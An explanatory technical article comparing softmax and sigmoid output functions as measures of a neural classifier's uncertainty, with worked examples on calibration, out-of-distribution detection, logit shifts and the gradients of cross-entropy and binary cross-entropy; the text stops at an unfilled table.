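# Softmax and Sigmoid Outputs as Measures of a Neural Classifier's Uncertainty

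## Logits, output functions and the kinds of uncertainty

A neural classifier is a network trained to assign inputs, such as photographs or patient records, to classes from a fixed list. For each input it computes one raw score per class, and a final function turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that people read as confidence. Softmax and sigmoid functions are both commonly used for this step. Softmax makes the numbers sum to one, so when the number for one class rises, the total for the others falls. A sigmoid converts each class's score separately, so all the numbers can be low or several can be high.

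The choice matters in practice because a deployed classifier will eventually receive an input of a kind absent from its training data, called an out-of-distribution input, and the output numbers are often the only place where a user could notice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. Neither label is right, but the network may pick one with high confidence if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. The change can also be subtler. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) describes a hospital that uses a model to predict complications. When the mix of patients or the treatment protocol changes, the predictions get worse, and the staff may find out only much later. Unlike the airplane, these patients still have a correct label, but the output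 may not show that the model has become less reliable.

### From features to outputs

The layers before the last turn the input into a list of numbers called features. For every class, the last layer stores one weight per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the list of features, wₖ and bₖ are the weights and bias of class k, and zₖ is that class's logit, the raw score before any output function is applied. For example, a network might have no biases and only two features, with values 2 and 0.5 for some picture. If the cat weights are 1 and 2, the cat logit is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. Dog weights of 1 and −2 give a logit of 1, and horse weights of −1 and 2 give −1. Logits have no upper or lower limit, and a logit of 3 means little until a function converts it to a known scale.

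Softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the total:

softmaxₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For the logits 3, 1 and −1 the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, and the outputs are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The sigmoid works on one logit at a time:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Applying a sigmoid to each of the same three logits gives 0.953, 0.731 and 0.269, which add up to 1.95. A classifier with one sigmoid per class, each trained to predict whether the input belongs to that class, is called a one-vs-all classifier. Softmax classifiers are normally trained with cross-entropy loss, and sigmoid classifiers with binary cross-entropy.

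A logit also means something different under each function. Solving the sigmoid equation for z gives log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the input belongs to the class, regardless of the other classes. Under softmax, a logit is the logarithm of the class's probability plus a constant shared by all the classes, which is why *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* (1991) calls the logits "unnormalised log probabilities". Changing that constant changes the sigmoid outputs but not the softmax outputs.

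John Bridle, of Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, introduced the name softmax in two papers presented in 1989 and published in 1990. In one of them, *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms*, Bridle wanted a network's outputs to form a probability distribution over the classes, which requires positive numbers that sum to one. Separate sigmoids (then usually called logistic functions) guarantee only that each output is between zero and one. Bridle considered that appropriate for yes-or-no events but "not sufficient" for choosing one class out of N. Softmax also makes the outputs sum to one, preserves the order of the logits and acts as a smooth version of picking the largest. The case for softmax therefore assumed from the start that exactly one of the listed classes is true, which is not so for the airplane.

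With only two classes, the two functions coincide. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z₁) gives

exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂))) = σ(z₁ − z₂)

so the softmax output for "cat" is simply a sigmoid of the difference between the cat and dog logits. Bhaskhar (2020), in *Interpreting logits*, works through the special case in which the second logit is fixed at 0. For logits of 3 and 1, both routes give 0.881. A spam filter with one sigmoid output and a spam filter with two softmax outputs are therefore the same kind of model: whatever probability "spam" does not get goes to "not spam". The choice begins to matter when every class has a sigmoid of its own. Cat and dog then score 0.953 and 0.731, and for an airplane both could, at least in principle, fall close to zero.

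### Kinds of uncertainty

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates the two standard kinds of uncertainty with a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. If the input is a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, even a very good model should be uncertain, because the classes overlap there. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and training on more digits of the same sort would not remove it. If the input is a picture of a shirt, the network should be uncertain because its training data contained no clothing. This is epistemic uncertainty, which further training data could in principle reduce. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the division in classification as class overlap versus lack of training support.

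Softmax can also divide probability between classes when there is no uncertainty, because more than one label can be correct. In Bhaskhar's examples, a film can be both a comedy and a romance, and a chest X-ray can show more than one disease. Separate sigmoids can give both genres 0.95. Softmax outputs must sum to 1, so two equally certain genres get at most 0.5 each, which is also what a good digit classifier would output for the stroke between 1 and 7.

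Softmax outputs do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A common summary is their entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that entropy is high for both kinds of uncertainty, so it cannot be used on its own to distinguish them.

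Several networks trained on the same task can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty better than one network can, because their predictions can differ. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating such ensembles, contrasts networks that all spread probability across the classes with networks that each favor a different class strongly. Suppose there are three networks and three classes. If every network gives each class a probability of one third, they all indicate that the input is ambiguous, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each network gives a different class a probability of one, the uncertainty is epistemic. The averaged output is one third per class in both cases, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The usual decomposition subtracts the average entropy of the individual networks from this total and treats the remainder as epistemic. The remainder is zero in the first case, where each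 network's own entropy is 1.58 bits, and 1.58 bits in the second, where each network's own entropy is zero. A single network provides no disagreement to measure, so any sign of epistemic uncertainty has to come from its own logits or features.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either, depending on the model and the features it receives. A sharper scan might settle whether the stroke is a 1 or a 7, which would show that the apparent randomness was missing information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the literature incoherent because researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty through densities, information and variance, and these quantities need not agree. It proposes starting from the decision at hand and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss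 of the best available action. This quantity is the entropy under logarithmic loss and the variance under squared error. The old terms are still useful as names for two causes of doubt, but treating them as two quantities that can be read off a network's output is misleading.

### Measures of a confidence score

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. If 60 predictions at confidence 0.9 are 80% correct, and 40 predictions at 0.6 are 60% correct, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result depends on the choice of bins. Scores can also be well calibrated but uninformative.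 For example, a classifier that is right 70% of the time and outputs a confidence of 0.7 for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot show which predictions are more doubtful.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how a score ranks examples, not on the score's scale. It is the chance that a random example from one group scores above a random example from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. If three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

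FPR95 is closer to how a detector is used in practice. It is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) measured it for the maximum softmax probability, the largest softmax output for an input, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the unfamiliar inputs were crops from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The FPR95 was 34.7%, so about a third of the unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. The AUROC on the same test was 95.3%, which gives a much more favorable impression of the detector.

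The gap is much wider for another network, trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, for which Liang and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.3% and an FPR95 of 99.2% against images of random noise. Both figures are possible if nearly all the noise images receive about the same confidence and about 84% of the photographs receive a higher one. A photograph then usually scores higher than a noise image, but a threshold low enough to keep 95% of the photographs also admits almost all the noise, so AUROC alone is not a reliable guide for setting a threshold.

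### Three separate tests

Anyone comparing softmax and sigmoid outputs has to state what the confidence is for. Calibration tests whether the confidence matches how often the model is right. Error detection tests whether the model's wrong answers on familiar inputs score lower than its right ones. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether unfamiliar inputs score lower than familiar ones. Writers often use "uncertainty" for all three, but a score can do well on one and badly on another.

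Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated the two detection problems separately and used the maximum softmax probability for both. Their MNIST classifier assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high as a probability of being correct, but the noise still ranked below real digits often enough for an AUROC of 90%. The same classifier was 86% confident on average in the digits it got wrong, yet its confidence separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 97%. Pearce and colleagues found that this pattern is general. Softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% on unfamiliar data across datasets and architectures, even though a softmax layer in isolation does not lower its confidence far from the training data. The case against softmax confidence on unfamiliar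 inputs is therefore much stronger when it is read as a probability than when it is used to rank inputs.

Correcting a classifier's confidence scores does not fix its failure to detect unfamiliar inputs. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out familiar data. Gillis and Trappenberg note that such corrections improve calibration on familiar inputs but do not by themselves make a network more robust to unfamiliar ones.

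Results on the two detection tests differ just as clearly. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 scores on 56 networks of identical design, trained on ImageNet photographs with different recipes. The scores include KNN, which measures the distance from an input's features to those of its nearest training examples, and GRAM, which uses statistics of the activity in both earlier and later layers of the network.

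| Score | AUROC for the model's own errors | AUROC, unfamiliar against correctly classified inputs | AUROC, unfamiliar against misclassified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

GRAM is very consistent at detecting unfamiliar inputs but no better than chance at detecting the network's mistakes. The maximum softmax probability is the best of the three at detecting mistakes, but that sensitivity means it gives similar scores to familiar images that the network gets wrong and to unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to a confusion between uncertainty about which label is correct and uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. A score based on the first kind of uncertainty rejects familiar inputs that are merely ambiguous and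 accepts unfamiliar inputs that the network misclassifies with confidence.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use one score and threshold to decide whether an input is familiar, and another score and threshold to decide whether to trust the label. They trained the same network design on CIFAR-100 once with ordinary cross-entropy loss and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at rejecting MNIST digits as unfamiliar, but the ordinary network was better at ranking its own errors. The ordinary network also did better when they counted both kinds of failure together. Across their wider experiments, a dedicated out-of-distribution score helped a lot when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but only a little when they were similar to it.

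## The same logits passed through softmax and through sigmoid

The simplest way to compare the two functions is to leave a trained network alone and replace only its last step. The features, weights and logits stay the same, so any difference in the outputs comes from the arithmetic. (Whether logits learned under softmax mean anything to a sigmoid depends on the training loss, a separate matter.) Here are three inputs to a network with the classes cat, dog and horse:

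| Logits | Softmax outputs | Sigmoid outputs | Sum of the sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 | 2.11 |
| −4, −5, −6 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.018, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.03 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.998, 0.993, 0.982 | 2.97 |

The softmax outputs are the same for all three inputs. The sigmoid outputs are very different, and for the logits (−4, −5, −6) they are all close to zero. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, gives as its reason for using sigmoids that all the outputs can be low at once. However, that study trained its classifiers with sigmoids instead of swapping them in afterwards.

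### The common shift

The rows of the table differ only by a constant. Subtracting 6 from each of the logits (2, 1, 0) gives (−4, −5, −6), and adding 4 gives (6, 5, 4). A constant c added to every logit of one input is a common shift. Under softmax it multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and therefore also their total, so it cancels:

exp(zₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(c) exp(zₖ) / (exp(c) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = softmaxₖ

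Adding a constant c to every logit changes the sigmoid outputs, because they are not divided by a sum over classes in which the factor exp(c) would cancel. The odds of a class, p / (1 − p), equal exp(z), so the shift multiplies the odds of every class by exp(c). Subtracting 6 from every logit divides the odds by about 403. The odds of "cat" go from 7.4 to 1 in favor to about 55 to 1 against, while its softmax output stays at 0.665.

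Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, rewrite the maximum softmax probability in a way that makes the loss easy to see:

maximum softmax probability = 1 / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_max)

The largest softmax output depends only on how far the other logits fall below the largest one. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" gives the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10 that assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 to a picture from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. The log-sum-exp scores (the logarithm of the softmax denominator) are 11.19 and 7.11. The logarithm of the largest softmax output is the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp score, so the maximum logits must have been about 11.2 and 7.1. Softmax removes nearly all of that difference. This is a single chosen pair, so it shows only that softmax can hide a difference between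 familiar and unfamiliar inputs, not that it usually does.

The common level of the logits may be noise or information. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of noise in *One Score, Two Decisions*, using a system that matches 12,741 phrases in medical texts to entries in a vocabulary. For each phrase, they drew a random offset and added it to all the candidate scores. The offset was unrelated to whether the match was correct. It did not change the ranking of the candidates, so the top match was still correct for 77.6% of the phrases. But the AUROC of the top score for separating correct matches from wrong ones fell from 82.2% without an offset to 77.3% with the smallest offset and 53.1% with the largest. The AUROC of the gap between the top two scores stayed at 79.6% throughout, because the offset cancels in the gap, as it does in softmax.

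The same paper also reports a case where the level is useful. A search system ranked 5,183 scientific abstracts for each of 300 claims, and Jiang and colleagues hid some of the abstracts so that certain claims had no relevant one left. The gap between the top two scores was better than the top score at indicating whether the first abstract was relevant, by 4 to 8 points of AUROC, but it was the worst of the three signals they tried at indicating whether any relevant abstract remained. Such a system is a ranker, not a softmax classifier, but adding the same constant to every score leaves the gap unchanged, just as it leaves softmax outputs unchanged. Removing the common level of the logits therefore loses useful information if the level reflects how well an input fits the classes, as when a cat-dog classifier is given an airplane, but is an improvement if the level varies for other reasons.

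### What survives and what is lost

Replacing softmax with sigmoids keeps every output between 0 and 1. It also keeps the order of the classes within an input, because both functions give a larger output to a larger logit. The predicted class is therefore the same, and it can be found without either function by taking the class with the largest logit, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out for softmax.

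This holds only if the user takes the largest sigmoid. The usual rule for sigmoids is to accept every class that reaches 0.5, which requires a logit of at least zero. That rule returns all three animals for (2, 1, 0) and for (6, 5, 4), and no animal for (−4, −5, −6). Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) prove in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* that picking the most probable of the permitted answers is at least as accurate as thresholding. When exactly one class is correct, that means picking the class with the largest logit. If only the correct class reaches 0.5, it also has the largest logit, so this rule is right whenever thresholding is.

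Sigmoid outputs generally don't sum to one, and several common uncertainty measures depend on that sum. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) lists the usual ways of reducing an output to one uncertainty number as the maximum probability, the entropy and the margin between the top two classes, all computed from a valid probability vector. Putting sigmoid outputs into the entropy formula gives misleading results. For the three inputs above, −Σ p log p is 0.99, 0.17 and 0.04 bits with sigmoid, compared with 1.20 bits for all three with softmax. The 0.04 bits for (6, 5, 4) would normally indicate near certainty about the class, but here all three classes have outputs above 0.98.

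A valid entropy for sigmoid outputs treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the three entropies. The total is 2.37 bits for (2, 1, 0) and 0.21 bits for each of the other two inputs. It measures uncertainty about which set of labels applies, and it is low for those two inputs because the outputs clearly favor the empty set for (−4, −5, −6) and the full set for (6, 5, 4).

Likelihood has a similar problem. The cross-entropy loss is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the sigmoids of (6, 5, 4) are used as the probabilities, the loss is below 0.02 whichever animal is in the picture. A network could therefore get a nearly perfect score on every example by making all its logits large. Binary cross-entropy prevents this by adding a loss for each wrong class with a high output. For (6, 5, 4), the total is 9.03 if the correct answer is "cat".

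The sigmoid outputs also give wrong expected costs. Suppose an action costs 10 euros whichever animal is present. Its expected cost is 10 euros, which is what the softmax outputs give. Multiplying each sigmoid output by 10 and adding the results gives 21.1, 0.3 and 29.7 euros for the three inputs.

But the swap loses no information, because the softmax outputs can be calculated from the sigmoid outputs. Each sigmoid output can be converted back to odds, which for the logits (2, 1, 0) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing these by their total of 11.11 gives the softmax outputs, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The sigmoid outputs can't be recovered from the softmax outputs, since the same softmax outputs fit all three rows of the table and infinitely many others.

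### Order across inputs

Detecting errors or unfamiliar inputs depends on how a score ranks different inputs, and softmax and sigmoid can produce different rankings. Suppose one photograph has the logits (5, 4.5, 0) and another has (1, −3, −3). The top softmax output is much higher for the second photograph (0.96 versus 0.62), but the top sigmoid output is higher for the first (0.99 versus 0.73).

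The photograph with the logits (5, 4.5, 0) has strong scores for two classes, and softmax divides the probability between them. The photograph with (1, −3, −3) has only a weak score for its best class, but the other scores are much lower. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that such reversals occur because every softmax output depends on all the logits, so softmax is not a monotone function of any single logit.

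Multiplying every logit by the same positive number can change which of two inputs has the higher softmax confidence. For the logits (1, 0, −10) and (1.5, 0, 0), the top softmax outputs are 0.73 and 0.69. Doubling every logit changes them to 0.88 and 0.91. Temperature scaling rescales logits in this way, so it can affect which inputs a softmax detector rejects first as well as the detector's calibration. It doesn't change how inputs rank by their largest sigmoid output, because the larger of two maximum logits remains larger after both are multiplied by the same positive number.

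The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the largest sigmoid output is the sigmoid of the maximum logit, and the two scores rank inputs in the same order. A threshold of 3 on the maximum logit accepts the same inputs as a threshold of sigmoid(3), about 0.953, on the largest sigmoid output. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any dataset, and a benchmark that includes both as separate methods for the same network duplicates the results.

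*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves the AUROC part of this for any strictly increasing function. It also shows that such a function can improve or worsen the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. The sigmoid maps the maximum logit to a value between 0 and 1, like a probability, without changing how it ranks inputs.

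Rounding creates one practical exception. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17, so inputs with maximum logits of 20 and 30 tie. Jiang and colleagues found a severe case of the same effect in LIRICAL, a tool that ranks rare diseases for a patient and reports both a likelihood ratio and a probability for the same ranking. The ratios run past 10²⁹, and the probability was at the top of its range in 79.8% of cases. The logit is therefore the better score when only the ranking matters.

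In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) trained a network with sigmoid outputs on MS-COCO, a set of photographs that often show several labelled objects, and tested whether it could detect pictures from 20 unfamiliar classes. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 90.3%, so the largest sigmoid output would have had the same. Passing the same logits through softmax and using the maximum probability lowered the AUROC by 19.6%. A likely reason is that many of the familiar photographs have several correct labels, so softmax gives none of them a high output. This disadvantage would be smaller in a task with one label per image, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers.

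### Sigmoids as independent yes-or-no events

The sigmoids for (2, 1, 0) add up to 2.11, so they can't be a distribution over three exclusive classes, but their sum can be read as an expected number of labels. To get a full probability model, one can treat each sigmoid as the probability that its label applies and assume that the labels are independent given the input. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes this as the simplest output layer for tasks with several labels, and a widely adopted one. The probability of any set of labels is then the product of σ(zₖ) for the labels in the set and 1 − σ(zₖ) for the rest. With three classes there are eight possible sets, including the empty one, and their probabilities add up to one.

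Softmax is hidden inside this model. The probability that no label applies is

P(none) = Πⱼ (1 − σ(zⱼ)) = Πⱼ 1 / (1 + exp(zⱼ))

To get the probability that class k applies and no other does, one replaces the factor 1 − σ(zₖ) by σ(zₖ). The ratio of these two numbers is the odds of class k, exp(zₖ), so

P(only k) = exp(zₖ) · P(none)

Adding this up over all classes gives the probability of exactly one "yes":

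P(exactly one) = P(none) · Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Now suppose we know that exactly one label applies. The conditional probability of class k is P(only k) divided by P(exactly one). The factor P(none) cancels, which leaves

P(only k | exactly one) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and this is the softmax output. Ledaguenel and colleagues derive the same identity as a special case of conditioning on a logical rule, and show that the training loss changes in step: minus the log of the conditional probability is ordinary cross-entropy. Softmax is therefore what remains of a set of independent sigmoids after one assumes that exactly one class is correct.

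The identity also makes it possible to check how plausible that assumption was before conditioning on it:

| Logits | No label | Exactly one label | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.016 | 0.178 | 0.806 |
| −4, −5, −6 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 0.0000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

For the logits (−4, −5, −6), the softmax output of 0.665 for "cat" is the probability of "cat" given that exactly one of the three labels applies. If the labels are treated as independent, the sigmoid outputs imply only a 2.7% chance of that condition being met, because all three labels are unlikely. The condition is even less likely to be met for (6, 5, 4), because all three sigmoid outputs are high and more than one label probably applies.

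The unconditional probability P(only k) is the softmax output multiplied by P(exactly one), so it can be high only if both factors are high. *SLOVA* (Wójcik, Grela and colleagues, 2022) uses the largest such value as a confidence score, because the largest sigmoid output can be high even when other classes' outputs are high. For the photographs in the reversal example, with logits of (5, 4.5, 0) and (1, −3, −3), this score is 0.005 and 0.66, so it ranks them in the same order as softmax confidence does.

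A weaker condition keeps the possibility that none of the classes is right. If at most one label applies, the empty set joins the single labels in the denominator. Relative to P(none) it has a weight of 1, so

P(only k | at most one) = exp(zₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

and the remaining probability, 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)), goes to "none of the above". This is the same as a softmax with an additional class whose logit is always zero. For (2, 1, 0) the outputs are 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083, with 0.083 for "none". For (−4, −5, −6) "none" gets 0.973, and for (6, 5, 4) it gets only 0.002. Unlike plain softmax, the formula responds to a common shift.

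In *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, Deng, Ding and colleagues derive this formula from a model in which users specify which labels exclude each other, and say that the extra 1 makes no practical difference. They explain in the supplement that adding a large constant to every logit makes the 1 negligible, with plain softmax as the limit, and that the standard task contains no "none of the above" examples. This is a good argument when every test image has one of the known labels, as in classification benchmarks. It doesn't apply to out-of-distribution inputs, because the correct answer for them is "none of the above", which only the 1 represents in the formula.

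All these calculations make the questionable assumption that the labels are independent. Three sigmoids give a probability for each class, but they don't determine the joint distribution. For the handwritten stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, perfectly calibrated sigmoids would give each digit 0.5, since half of such strokes are ones and half are sevens. Multiplying as if the labels were independent gives a 25% chance that the stroke is neither digit and a 25% chance that it is both, although every such stroke has exactly one correct label. A high P(none) can therefore come from ambiguity between known classes, so it is not the probability that an input is unfamiliar.

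### Dividing the sigmoids by their sum

People who want sigmoid outputs to look like a distribution often divide them by their total. The resulting values sum to one, but they differ from both the softmax outputs and the original sigmoids. For logits (2, 1, 0), they are 0.417, 0.346 and 0.237. They differ from the softmax outputs because softmax divides the odds, rather than the probabilities, by their sum.

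When all logits are very negative, softmax and the normalized sigmoids nearly agree, because a small probability is almost equal to its odds. The logits (−4, −5, −6) give normalized sigmoids of 0.662, 0.247 and 0.091, very close to the softmax outputs. When all logits are large, every sigmoid is near 1 and the normalized values are almost uniform. The logits (6, 5, 4) give 0.336, 0.334 and 0.330. This makes the largest normalized value a perverse confidence score. Of the three inputs, it is highest for the one whose sigmoids are all below 0.02 and lowest for the one whose sigmoids are all above 0.98, the exact reverse of the order given by the largest sigmoid.

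Dividing by the sum also discards any information the sum carried. Sigmoids of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and so do sigmoids of 0.08, 0.04 and 0.04, so low outputs are no longer available as a possible sign of an unfamiliar input. In a related test on their medical phrases, Jiang and colleagues found that rescaling each phrase's candidate scores to a fixed sum lowered the AUROC of the top score for correct matches from 82.2% to 70.4%, even though the order of the candidates did not change. These scores were similarities rather than sigmoids, and softmax reached 79.1% to 80.2% on them, depending on the temperature.

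Dividing by the sum is still sometimes better. Suppose a two-class problem has exclusive labels and perfectly calibrated sigmoids of 0.8 and 0.2. These already add up to one, so division correctly leaves them unchanged. Softmax turns their logits, 1.39 and −1.39, into 0.94 and 0.06, which is overconfident. The conditioning argument fails here because the two events are not independent. One happens exactly when the other does not, and each sigmoid already reflects this, so softmax in effect counts the same evidence twice.

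## What each training loss teaches the logits

The loss used to train a network largely determines whether the common level of its logits means anything. Training lowers the loss in small steps, guided by the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. Training pushes a logit down when its gradient is positive and up when it is negative.

### The two losses and their gradients

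Let y be the correct class, and let the target tₖ be 1 for that class and 0 for every other. Cross-entropy loss, minus the log of the softmax output for the correct class, can be written as

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax output. The second term adds −1 for the correct class only, so

∂L/∂zₖ = softmaxₖ − tₖ

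Binary cross-entropy adds up one log loss per class:

L = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ log(1 + exp(zⱼ)), summed over the wrong classes j

The derivative is σ(z) − 1 for the correct class and σ(z) for each wrong one, which gives

∂L/∂zₖ = σ(zₖ) − tₖ

Both gradients are the output minus the target. Here they are for the three inputs used earlier, supposing that all three are pictures of cats:

| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Cross-entropy gradients | Sum | Binary cross-entropy gradients | Sum |
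|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | −0.335, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | −0.119, 0.731, 0.500 | 1.11 |
| −4, −5, −6 | −0.335, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | −0.982, 0.007, 0.002 | −0.97 |
| 6, 5, 4 | −0.335, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | −0.002, 0.993, 0.982 | 1.97 |

The gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the logits always sum to zero, because the softmax outputs and the targets both sum to one. This sum is the rate at which the loss changes when all the logits rise by the same amount, so cross-entropy does not determine the constant added to every logit. The loss is 0.41 in all three rows.

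Under binary cross-entropy, the losses are 2.13, 4.03 and 9.03, and each input's gradients sum to the total of its sigmoids minus one. For (6, 5, 4), training mostly pushes "dog" and "horse" down. For (−4, −5, −6), it mostly pushes "cat" up. If training could only shift an input's three logits by the same amount, all three inputs would end at about (0.2, −0.8, −1.8), where the sigmoids sum to one. A logit of zero always means even odds that the input belongs to that class.

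Li, Xiao and Shen (2025) point out in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* that cross-entropy gives two cat pictures with the same softmax output the same push, however far apart their cat logits are, so the gap between those logits can persist. Under binary cross-entropy, the picture with the lower cat logit gets the larger push.

### Proper scoring and the ideal outputs

A loss for probability forecasts is a proper scoring rule if forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other forecast gives a higher expected loss. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected log loss is 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.693 for 0.5 and 0.765 for 0.9. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. For the same event, its expected value is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so it rewards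 overconfidence.

Both training losses are strictly proper, and we can prove this from their gradients. Suppose inputs that look a certain way are cats 70% of the time, dogs 20% and horses 10%. Averaging the gradient over these labels replaces each target with the probability qₖ of that class, so the expected gradients are softmaxₖ − qₖ and σ(zₖ) − qₖ. Both losses are convex in the logits, so a point with zero gradient is a minimum. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the outputs are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for both softmax and sigmoid.

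Binary cross-entropy scores each class's sigmoid separately. With mutually exclusive classes, the ideal sigmoids still sum to one, because the true probabilities do. A sum far from one therefore suggests an estimation error or an unfamiliar input, for which the training labels never determined the outputs. But a sum of one doesn't rule out either problem. Sigmoids of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 are wrong for the animals above, and an unfamiliar input can also produce a sum of one.

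Even when individual outputs are wrong, the mean sigmoid or softmax output for a class over the training set equals that class's share of the data, provided training reaches a minimum and puts no penalty on the biases. This is because the gradient for a class's bias is the average of output minus target over all the examples, and it is zero at a minimum. The sum of the sigmoids therefore averages exactly one over the training set, although the sum for a single input can be well above or below one.

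### The undetermined level under cross-entropy

Keren, Sabato and Schuller (2017), in *Fast Single-Class Classification and the Principle of Logit Separation*, use two examples to show that a single logit can be misleading after training with cross-entropy. The first input belongs to class 1 and has logits (2a, a), and the second belongs to class 2 and has logits (−2a, −a). The total loss is 2 log(1 + exp(−a)), which approaches zero as a grows. But the logit for class 2 is a on the input that does not belong to class 2 and −a on the input that does. Keren and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the binary cross-entropy is low enough, because every correct logit in the training set must then exceed every wrong one.

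They also tested whether one logit is enough to find the images of one class. On CIFAR-10, they set each class's threshold to accept 90% of that class's images. About 33% of the accepted images belonged to other classes after training with cross-entropy, compared with 21% after binary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, the figure was 87% for both losses.

Li and colleagues compare the minima of cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy. Their analysis treats the features as free variables, penalizes large weights and features, and assumes that every class has the same number of examples and that the number of features is at least the number of classes minus one. They prove that binary cross-entropy then leads to the same geometry that earlier work had established for cross-entropy. In this geometry, called neural collapse, all examples of a class have identical features, the class centers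 are separated by equal angles that are as large as possible (120 degrees for three classes), and each class's weights point towards its center.

Under either loss, all classes have the same bias at a minimum, but the losses differ in what that bias can be. With cross-entropy, it can be any number unless the biases are penalized, in which case the best value is zero whatever the data. Binary cross-entropy has a single best value with or without a penalty. This is because, at the minimum, an expression that rises with the bias must equal one that falls with it, and they can be equal at only one value.

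To test this, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on MNIST digits with no penalty on the biases. They repeated the training with nine average starting biases between 0 and 10. They subtract the bias from a class's score instead of adding it, so a large bias means a low logit. The table shows results for the lowest and highest starting biases with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for updating the weights. The last two columns show the sigmoid of the average logits.

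| Training loss | Starting bias | Final bias | Logit, correct digit | Logit, wrong digits | Sigmoid, correct digit | Sigmoid, each wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
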